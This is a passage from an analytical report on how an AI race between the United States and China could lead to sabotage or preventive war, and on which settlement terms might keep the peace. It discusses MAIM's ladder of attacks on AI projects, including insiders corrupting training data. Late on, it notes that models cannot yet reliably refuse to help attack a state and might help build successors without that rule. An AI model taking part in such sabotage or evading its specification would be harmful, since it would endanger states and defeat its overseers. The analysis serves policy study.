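| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 to February 1922 | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | about half |
| New START (American and Russian nuclear weapons) | May 2009 to April 2010 | 11 | 3 times | 4.6 times | a tenth |
| Iran nuclear deal | November 2013 to July 2015 | 20 | 7 times | 16 times | a seventieth |
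| SALT I (American and Soviet missiles) | November 1969 to May 1972 | 30 | 20 times | 64 times | a six-hundredth |

The count for Iran starts at an interim agreement, but Iran began talks with European governments about its nuclear programme in 2003. Ratification also adds time. The Washington treaty and New START each took about 21 months from the first session to entry into force, long enough for software capability to double three times.

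An eight-month lag is shorter than all these negotiations except Washington's. With that lag, if the United States and China had opened talks in April 2026 that lasted as long as New START's, China would have had models as good as the best American ones of that month well before the signing. Such talks would also have lasted longer than the three months between the first completed attack on "The Last Ones" and Kimi K3's, and longer than OpenAI's completion rate took to double.

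Changes in the gap matter more for relative power than these multiples. In the year to June 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by 10 to 15 percent on benchmarks, and by October the reported figure was 3 percent. By the end of November, observers expected the American lead to grow to nine months. Talks as long as those on the Iran deal could have started when China seemed to be catching up and finished when it seemed to be falling behind. Each side would at some point have had a reason to delay in the hope of better terms.

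The Washington conference reached agreement quickly, partly because everyone could count battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it by naming the ships each navy should scrap. AI has no comparable unit. Computing power is the nearest, but Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a limit on chips would lose much of its effect as chips and software improved.

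Technology can change during arms talks, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT I. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and both sides added thousands over the next decade.

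## Would rivals break a settlement, or attack, to stop an AI lead?

Neither superpower attacked the other over the new warheads of the 1970s, partly because each could still destroy the other whatever its rival built. Some researchers think AI could be more dangerous because it might end that balance. They mostly mean superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, which nobody has built yet. Others think the danger of war is low. Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead in AI would help against a nuclear-armed rival, and how much the rival would lose by stopping that lead.

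### The argument that rivals will attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that great powers would act to stop any rival that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The leading state could subdue everyone else if it kept control of its AI, and every country would be in danger if it lost control, so the others would have reason to disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

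Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with spying on developers' phones and messages, then moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders corrupt training data or hackers make chips fail more often. Above that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missiles aimed at data centres, and finally threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The results of training a model are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur could pass off much of the damage as bad luck. Defence would also be difficult. A developer could bury its data centres, but this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the work in the meantime.

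Hendrycks and colleagues describe a tacit settlement in which no state tries for a monopoly and states enforce that rule themselves. This would get around the commitment problem, because a declining state that can stop a rival's growth at any time doesn't need to trust the rival's promises.

According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it will have a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if Chinese and Russian leaders understand it too, they should see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might gamble that a limited attack, by hackers or conventional missiles, would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a race could avoid this danger. The rivals might not grasp what is at stake, but that contradicts the case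 for racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for one of its size. Or the rivals might think they can still win, but then the United States might lose. A promise to share the gains would not easily remove the danger, because nobody could force a state with overwhelming power to keep it.

This argument is sound about what follows from certain beliefs, but it gives no evidence that governments hold them. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage would have to come in a sudden leap, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. The present situation seems closest to their third case, because Chinese developers are only months behind and may expect to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats belief in a decisive advantage as a reason for preventive war, and adds that a state's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race.

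### How large a shift would justify an attack?

In Powell's model, very patient leaders start a preventive war only if the expected shift Δ exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed stakes that the war would destroy. If an all-out nuclear war would destroy 0.9 of the stakes, the threshold is 9, which no shift can reach, so the model predicts no such war. If a cyberattack on the rival's data centres and the rival's response would together destroy only 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.01. A state that would not start a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI could therefore have reason to sabotage it over a shift of just over one percentage point.

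This comparison makes sabotage look better than it is, because the threshold rule assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, whereas a developer can restart a ruined training run. Suppose that a rival's lead would cost the saboteur 0.3 of the disputed revenue every year, and that δ = 0.99, so that one year's revenue is 0.01 of the total. If sabotage costs 0.01 of the total, delaying the rival by a year is not worth it, because that saves only 0.3 of a year's revenue. The delay would have to last more than three years. The Stuxnet computer worm also caused only a temporary setback. It damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium.

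A short delay might be enough if it let the saboteur catch up. A one-year delay could do that for a state eight months behind, but it would help a state five years behind very little. Sabotage therefore helps close rivals most, and they also have the best chance of winning without it.

An attack with small direct losses may also lead to a much more destructive war. If there is a 5 percent chance that sabotage leads to a nuclear war that destroys 0.9 of the stakes, the expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.055 and the threshold to about 0.06. If the chance is 20 percent, the threshold is about 0.23, nearly as high as for a conventional war that destroys a fifth of the stakes. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, writes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that he thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage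 large attacks on either country's AI industry. Below some level, an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side is likely to know exactly where that level is.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons also reduce what a country with a lead in AI could win by fighting. Suppose that A and B each hold half of what they dispute, and that war would destroy 90% of it. Even if A became certain to win, it would get only the remaining 10%, so it would rather keep its half. B therefore would not have to concede anything as A grew stronger. A's growth would endanger this settlement only if it also made war much less destructive.

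Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in the same collection about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Even with a far larger arsenal, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up those weapons. In Fearon's view, AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

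He thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores among decoys, and carry out thousands of steps that it could never test together. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs past it.

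Fearon suggested that strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could protect orders to nuclear forces. The encryption part of this case has weakened since he wrote, because in 2026 AI models found flaws in some widely used encryption. Printed random codes would still be safe, since they do not depend on mathematical problems that an AI might solve, but submarines and launchers have to carry enough of them.

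Nuclear deterrence also leaves room for smaller wars. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI well in battle might seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting helped disable American forces nearby. If both sides expected such a war to stay limited and to destroy 0.2 of what was at stake, the threshold for preventive war would return to 0.25. AI could then upset the tacit settlement over Taiwan without threatening either great power's survival. Even if AI did not cause such a war, data centres might be targets in it. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

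But suppose B's leaders believe that A will soon be able to destroy their nuclear weapons and win for certain, losing the equivalent of only 0.2 of the prize. A could then expect 0.8 from war, which would leave B with at most 0.2. An all-out nuclear war now, with even odds, would be worth only 0.05 to B, so B would still rather give in than start one. But B could also sabotage A. If B loses 0.01 by doing so and success ends the threat for good, B keeps 0.49 when the sabotage succeeds and gets 0.05 when it leads to nuclear war. B then does better by sabotaging A than by giving in, even if the chance of nuclear war is nearly two in three.

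That result depends heavily on how leaders value nuclear war. The model includes only the loss of the disputed revenue, not tens of millions of deaths. If B's leaders valued nuclear war at −1, far worse than losing everything in dispute, they would accept a risk of about one in five. Leaders who believed their country's survival was at stake might accept a much higher risk, since nothing could compensate them for losing their independence.

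*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The paper considers such risk-taking especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. The threshold rule therefore helps explain why leaders would not choose nuclear war, but it poorly predicts how much risk of one they would accept.

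### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

MAIM's critics doubt that threats of sabotage would produce a stable standoff. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out their objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that no obvious event would show when to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could use it to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

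Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side had weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first.

The objection about the number of targets is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind one giant government project that a satellite could easily spot, while their critics had in mind a whole industry. American chips belong to many companies, so a Chinese attack on a few sites might not slow the United States much. A single national project in China would be easier to disable. Vulnerability may therefore be less mutual than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies. But the difficulty of sabotage by hacking depends more on the number of leading developers, which is small, than on the number of buildings.

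The lack of a threshold is a more serious problem. A state's ability to sabotage its rival may shrink as the rival's AI improves, because better AI could also find intruders and repair flaws. The Allies had the same problem after 1919, when they could easily enforce the Treaty of Versailles only while their troops were on the Rhine. A state that relied on MAIM would have to act early, when it had the least evidence that the danger was real.

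Covert sabotage is also a weak way to send a warning. If a developer thinks its training run failed by accident, it will try again. If it recognises the attack, its government may retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country. Mueller notes that retaliation in kind might not deter a state that was losing the race, because it might gladly accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for greater damage to its rival's. An attack that costs almost nothing can be tempting even when it is unlikely to work, so good defences do not necessarily deter it.

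China may have little wish to sabotage American AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies go first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. They would then want spies in American laboratories much more than saboteurs, since a ruined model would be useless to them. The lag of six to nine months is small enough to make this plan reasonable, provided that copying continues to work.

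### Progress that rivals cannot see

Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not how capable the models inside it are. This makes war harder to predict from the balance of power, because a government may act on a shift that is not happening. In the earlier example of hidden arming, a state needed much less suspicion to attack when it had little to lose by attacking. Sabotage risks less than all-out war, so secrecy should increase needless sabotage much more than it increases war. Secrecy could also lead a developer whose training run failed for ordinary reasons to blame a foreign government.

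The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got. She argues that faster and more open development could be safer because it would shorten this period. Faster development without openness would probably be more dangerous, because governments would have less time to find out whether their fears were justified. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect companies' commercial interests to keep most breakthroughs visible. Those interests do make the products companies sell visible, but not their unreleased models, and a government could keep a military system secret for much longer.

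### Disagreement about whether dominance is possible

Powell's model assumes that both sides expect the same shift in power. But one government may expect AI to be revolutionary while another expects it to be merely useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials who have never dealt with superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war.

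IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the MAIM argument as three claims, the first about what China will expect from an American superintelligence. The evidence so far does not favour that claim. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual and think that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as how strong the best model is.

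The greatest danger would arise if the leading state doubted that dominance was possible and the trailing state believed it was. The leader would see no reason to offer compensation or restraint, and the trailing state might take its silence as a sign of bad intentions. The leader's own citizens could make this worse. In 2024 a commission advising the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Katzke and Futerman also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped that democracies could use AI to turn their military superiority into an "eternal 1991". Mueller points out that companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, since large promises attract investors. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether such claims are marketing or real plans.

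The newsletter Import AI concludes that officials need to understand powerful AI to govern it well, but that they may become more willing to attack if they come to believe it will transform the balance of power. The risk therefore depends on what leaders believe as well as on what AI can do, and these beliefs could change much faster than armies do.

### Gains that may be permanent

A declining state can often hope to recover by finding allies, copying its rival's weapons or waiting for the rival's growth to slow. Some researchers think superintelligence would remove that hope, because its owner could also be first to invent every later weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research by itself. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and the lead might last indefinitely.

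In the model, it matters a great deal how long a lead lasts. If a lead costs B 0.3 of the revenue each year for three years, B loses about 0.9 of a year's revenue. If the lead lasts forever and δ = 0.99, B loses 30 years' revenue. Sabotage that costs one year's revenue and reliably stops the lead would not be worthwhile against the three-year lead, but it clearly would be against the permanent one. Whether leaders expect a lead to last for years or forever may therefore matter more than its size.

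Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and years to pass between a discovery and its use in weapons or factories. So no single step would give one side complete control, and the other side would have time to respond. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that any lead will last long enough to reshape the international order. Recent experience supports them, since American developers have led for years without pulling far ahead. But this record is weak evidence about AI that can do most of the research itself, which does not yet exist.

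### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Most of the debate concerns a trailing state that attacks to stop its rival. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied a framework of the variables that shape this risk to three scenarios. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, but found that a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same finding.

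The bargaining model helps to explain why a state with an AI monopoly might attack its rivals. Such a state is the strongest it will ever be relative to them, so it is the declining state even though it is ahead. It also knows what its AI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. If the AI has made its forces more effective, the state may expect to lose less in an attack than before. With rivals only months behind, it would not have long to decide.

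The closest historical case, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, suggests that even a monopoly may not lead to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but let it proceed. The preventive attacks that states did carry out, such as those on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China has had them since 1964, which is a good reason to think that an American monopoly on AGI would not lead to an all-out attack on China, but a much weaker reason to rule out sabotage.

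### War games and a formal model

No government has yet faced this decision, so researchers have studied it through exercises. RAND runs two-hour sessions in which players advise a simulated American national security adviser during a crisis over AI. Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in one scenario, players who thought the first state to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

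That result is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on the stakes and with the debate over leaders' beliefs. It is weak evidence of how likely war is, because RAND designed the exercises to prepare officials for crises, not to predict what governments would do. The players also risked nothing, and their view of Chinese intentions came from the scenario and their own assumptions. Real leaders would face the consequences of an attack, which might make them more cautious, but they would also face pressures that a two-hour exercise leaves out.

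*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the problem as a game between two states. If they meet only once, each sabotages the other in equilibrium, and the chance of a decisive new weapon and the advantage of striking first make matters worse. A single meeting makes cooperation harder, since neither state has to worry about what the other will do next time. The result also depends on the payoffs Root assigns to each side. Cooperation can become possible when he adds dangers that accumulate for both, such as misuse and loss of control over AI.

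## What terms could let a settlement among AI powers last?

Shared dangers may give the United States and China a reason to cooperate, but a settlement also needs terms that the stronger side will still keep as its lead grows. In Powell's model, a declining state keeps the peace if the best terms it can count on are worth at least as much to it as war now. Negotiators can therefore try to reduce the coming shift in power, make concessions to the declining state early, protect what it will get later, or make an attack less worthwhile.

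Suppose that two AI powers, A and B, have agreed to split a disputed yearly revenue equally. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a limited war, which would permanently destroy 20% of the revenue. Both expect A's lead in AI to grow within a year, raising its chance of winning to 0.8. This increase of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.25. If δ = 0.99, war now is worth 40 times the yearly revenue to B, while the best peace that A can credibly promise is worth 36.64 times, so B attacks.

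| Added to the settlement | Best credible peace, worth to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.64 | war |
| A cap that keeps A's chance of winning to 0.75 | 40.60 | peace |
| Inspections that confirm the coming shift | 36.64 | war |
| A formula that adjusts the terms every year | 36.64 | war |
| A payment to B now of another 3.4 years' revenue | 40.04 | peace |
| A penalty of 3.4 years' revenue if A attacks | 40.01 | peace |
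| Defences that keep A's chance of winning to 0.7 | 44.56 | peace |

### Limiting the shift

Under the cap in this example, A gives up only a sixth of the expected rise in its chances and can get 59.40 from peace, compared with 40 from war. Chadefaux describes the same bargain, in which a rising state avoids war by giving up some of its future strength.

Computing power is the obvious thing to cap, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. One proposal is to build the limit into the chips, with mechanisms that restrict what anyone can run on them. Two of the designers of these mechanisms, called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," have discussed using them to preserve an international balance of power. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the technology might still need several years of development.

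Verification is the hardest part, because each side would have to believe that its rival's known AI systems obey the limit and that the rival has no secret ones. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear facilities are visible and have few other uses, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need to see both economic and military secrets.

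The United States and China would also have to agree on a ratio of computing power. The United States has seven to nine times as much as China, so a cap at present levels would hold China to less than 15 percent of the American total. Japan left the Washington treaty because it would not accept 60 percent of the American tonnage. An equal cap at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up more than 85 percent of its capacity. Software could still improve even under a fair ratio.

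A cap that prevents war may not prevent sabotage. In the example, B still faces a shift of 0.25, and a shift of a few percentage points can be enough to justify sabotage that would stop it for good.

### Would both sides keep to a cap?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models whether two rival countries would hold back in a race to AGI. Each country chooses to develop AI at a normal pace or to race by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff F and the other a smaller payoff S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while its rival races has a smaller chance, x. If either races, both countries' payoffs fall by k, which represents the added risk of accidents, misuse or war.

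Neither country gains by abandoning a pact to hold back if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) < k

The left side is the advantage of racing alone. If F = 100, S = 40 and x = 0.2, it is 18. The table shows each country's expected payoff when k is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| Shared cost k | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 25 | 70 | 63 | 27 | 45 |

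When k is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. When k is 25, neither has a reason to break the pact first. But if one country expects the other to race, it will race too, because the danger is there anyway and holding back only reduces its chance of being first. So two governments that both fear AI can still end up racing.

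A pact is easier to keep if the countries choose repeatedly and can punish cheating. Suppose k = 10, and in each round before AGI arrives a country earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 5 if it races alone. One breach ends the pact for good. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the pact is worth 97 and breaking it 82.5. If the chance is 70 percent, keeping it is worth 71.3 and breaking it 74.4.

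The pact therefore weakens as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI arriving, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be. If both countries expected that chance to rise until the pact broke down, the threat of ending the pact would deter violations less from the start.

These figures also depend on the assumption that countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back. Root similarly assumes in his model that mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth. But racing brings better products sooner, and companies that profit from them would press their governments to keep racing.

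In the RAND model, both countries start out even and agree about the risks. A leading country has more reason than its rival to accept a pact that freezes their positions. A trailing country that can copy its rival's work gives up less by holding back, because copying increases S and narrows the gap between F and S.

The length of a round in this model depends on how long it takes to notice a breach. If each side could detect cheating within weeks, AGI would be much less likely to arrive before the other side responded.

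### Making the shift visible

Openness prevents wars that start from false suspicion. Suppose B in the first example does not know whether A's lead will grow. The best credible peace is worth 60.40 to B if the lead does not grow, so B attacks only if it is at least 86 percent sure that it will. Inspections would remove the remaining risk of attacking a rival whose lead was not going to grow. They would do much more to prevent mistaken sabotage, which states may attempt on weaker suspicion.

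But inspections can start a war. If B thinks there is an even chance that A's lead will grow, peace is worth about 48.5 to B and it does not attack. If inspectors then confirm the growth, the value falls to 36.64 and B attacks. A government that agreed to inspections without agreeing to limit its growth might give its rival a reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through verifiable watermarks or separate hardware, without trying to make all AI visible. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices and to avoid losing access to valuable markets.

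Such labels would help a government identify a military system that uses AI, but they would not show how good a rival's unreleased models are. If a company found a way to speed up its own research tenfold, the discovery would be civilian, and it might matter more than any weapon the cartel had labelled.

### Revising the terms by formula

Automatic revision can solve the problem that Armenia and Azerbaijan had, where the terms stayed the same for 26 years while power shifted. A settlement could tie each side's allowance of advanced chips, or its share of a disputed market, to agreed measurements and update it every six months, because a review every few years would come too late for AI. An automatic rule would also avoid the weakness of Article 19 of the League Covenant, which let any state that stood to lose block a change.

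None of this reassures B. The model already lets the two sides change the terms every year, and a formula that follows relative power would guarantee the decline that B wants to escape. Once A has a 0.8 chance of winning, it can expect war to bring it 0.64 of each year's revenue, so no formula that gives it less will last. That leaves B with at most 0.36 a year, but B would need about 0.39 in every later year to prefer peace, even if it received all of the first year's revenue.

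The formula could also make the shift larger. If a state's share depends on its measured strength, each side has a new reason to build up that strength. The two sides would also quarrel over what to measure, since one could lead in benchmark scores and the other in chip supplies.

### Compensating the declining side

A can also prevent the war by paying B before the shift happens. In the best credible peace, A already gives up all of the first year's revenue, so it would have to raise another 3.4 years' worth, perhaps by borrowing. A would still end up with about 60, compared with 40 from war.

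AI powers could share the technology itself to help a settlement last. Abraham and colleagues describe a proposal for a global consortium, modelled on Cold War arms control, that would offer real-time access to the best models. Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, lists technology sharing among the inducements that could make a rival prefer the existing situation to an attack. In RAND's race model, sharing increases S, which reduces the advantage of being first and makes a pact easier to keep.

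Access to a model is a weak concession because the owner can withdraw it. If A lets B use its systems over the internet, B still has to trust A to keep its promise once A is stronger, which was the original problem. A copy of the model would be safer for B, since A could not take it back. But the copy would lose value quickly, because China has been matching American models in about eight months anyway. The copy might also help B build weapons.

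A state that fears dependence on its rival may prefer to make worse chips at home than to buy better ones that the rival could stop supplying. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence. He said China was trying to build up its own chip industry. A state with this fear would probably treat access to its rival's AI models in the same way.

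### Making promises binding

A will keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Once A is strong, fighting for 64% of the revenue instead of keeping its agreed half would gain it a total of 14 years' revenue, so preserving the equal split would take a penalty at least that large. A smaller penalty of 3.4 years' revenue would be enough to prevent war, because it would weaken A's threats and let B count on just over 39% of the revenue each year.

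Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. In their game, a state with that power gains V by turning on its rival but loses m if it had promised not to. If m is at least as large as V, the promise can hold and the rival need not attack early.

A promise reveals little about a state's intentions in this game, because a state that planned to break it would make the same promise. Spending money up front doesn't show good faith either, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one by avoiding an early attack and so would be at least as willing to pay.

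Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect every kind of commitment. First, power changes. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer, and a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Second, intentions change. New leaders may not share their predecessors' aims, and the same leaders may want more once they can get it.

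The simplest commitments are public pledges and laws. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, which would make a pledge not to strike first harder and more embarrassing to break. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained by it. Such a law might also fail to cover an attack by AI systems. One bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might not involve troops or last that long.

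Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that defines how it should behave. If every American model reliably refused to help attack another state's independence, the US government could not use them to do so. But no developer can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can easily remove such training. A model that followed the rule might also help design a successor that did not. A method for making the rule permanent would be dangerous too, because it could also lock in bad rules.

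Another way is to put something valuable where the rising state would lose it by attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a deposit of money with a repayment date, this arrangement could last indefinitely, so the United States could not wait until it had its property back.

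The host would need to be able to act before the United States disabled it. An attacker would have to hit its rival and the host at once, which is harder than hitting the rival alone, but a state with overwhelming power might manage it. The chips would also lose value as better ones came out, so the rival would again be relying on a promise, that the United States would keep adding new chips to maintain a large enough penalty.

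Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A country could use them to defend itself but not to strike first. Its rivals would need to know that the restriction was real, that the country was not building unrestricted replacements, and that shields made up most of its arsenal. Either side might also try to fool the sensors that detect attacks. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a rival's airspace, because it is easier to determine where a missile is than who started a war.

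Under automatic degradation, a first strike would trigger the loss of something the attacker needs, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial precedent. If one party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran from them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty might fall on an innocent state after a false alarm, but allowing anyone to stop it would give a powerful state a way to avoid punishment.

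Patell and Guest think these last three ideas are far outside normal policy, and say it is far from obvious that the United States should adopt them. More hopefully, they suggest that a rival may not need much reassurance, because it may doubt that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, that the United States will get it first, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states.

The example partly supports them. If B would still get 0.36 a year after A broke its promise of an equal split, B keeps the peace as long as it thinks A is at least 28 percent likely to keep the promise permanently. If B would then get only 0.16 a year, the same as it could get from war, it needs to be about 70 percent sure. Several weak commitments might together make B 28 percent sure, but probably not 70 percent.

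### Reducing what a lead can do

B would also have less to fear if A's lead were less useful in a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. They took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr also includes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, in his alternative to threats of sabotage.

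With this approach, a state can protect itself without trusting anyone. If B secured its networks and hid its missile launchers so well that A's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, the shift would be 0.2 and B would not attack. B could also make war more destructive. Raising the share that war destroys from 0.20 to 0.23 would be enough on its own to keep the peace.

In this model, weapons that can survive an attack help to keep the peace, but protecting industry could make war more likely. If both countries learned to keep their economies running through an attack, war might destroy only 0.1 of the revenue. The threshold would then fall to about 0.11, and B would attack even if its defences had limited the shift to 0.2.

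It also matters which side improves its defences. Frelinger and Mueller write for the United States, which currently leads and so corresponds to A. If A protected its data centres well enough to raise its present chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55, war would be worth only 36 to B, and B would not attack. But B would still lose ground every year afterwards, and it might attack before A finished the work. A settlement that both sides wanted to keep would need B's defences to improve too, and A would have to accept that its lead was worth less. The American warning in December 2026 about weak encryption had some of this effect, since it let China change its codes too.

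### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

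These steps make AI a little more visible. The two sides also plan to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could help each government judge its rival's released models. But the incident channel is for accidents and emergencies, and neither government has to report progress. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

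The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

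A rule about human control could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. It does little to stop preventive war, which human leaders would choose. It also does not bind either side in Patell and Guest's sense, because the governments have announced no penalty for breaking it and a breach would be hard for outsiders to detect.

American policy is moving away from limits and compensation. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the day of the summit, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In the RAND model's terms, he does not seem to think that the shared danger outweighs the advantage of being first. China has not publicly offered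 limits of its own in these talks either.

The US and Chinese governments meet often enough to revise terms quickly. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have set no numerical limits on AI that such meetings could adjust. The main business left for Miami appears to be tariffs.
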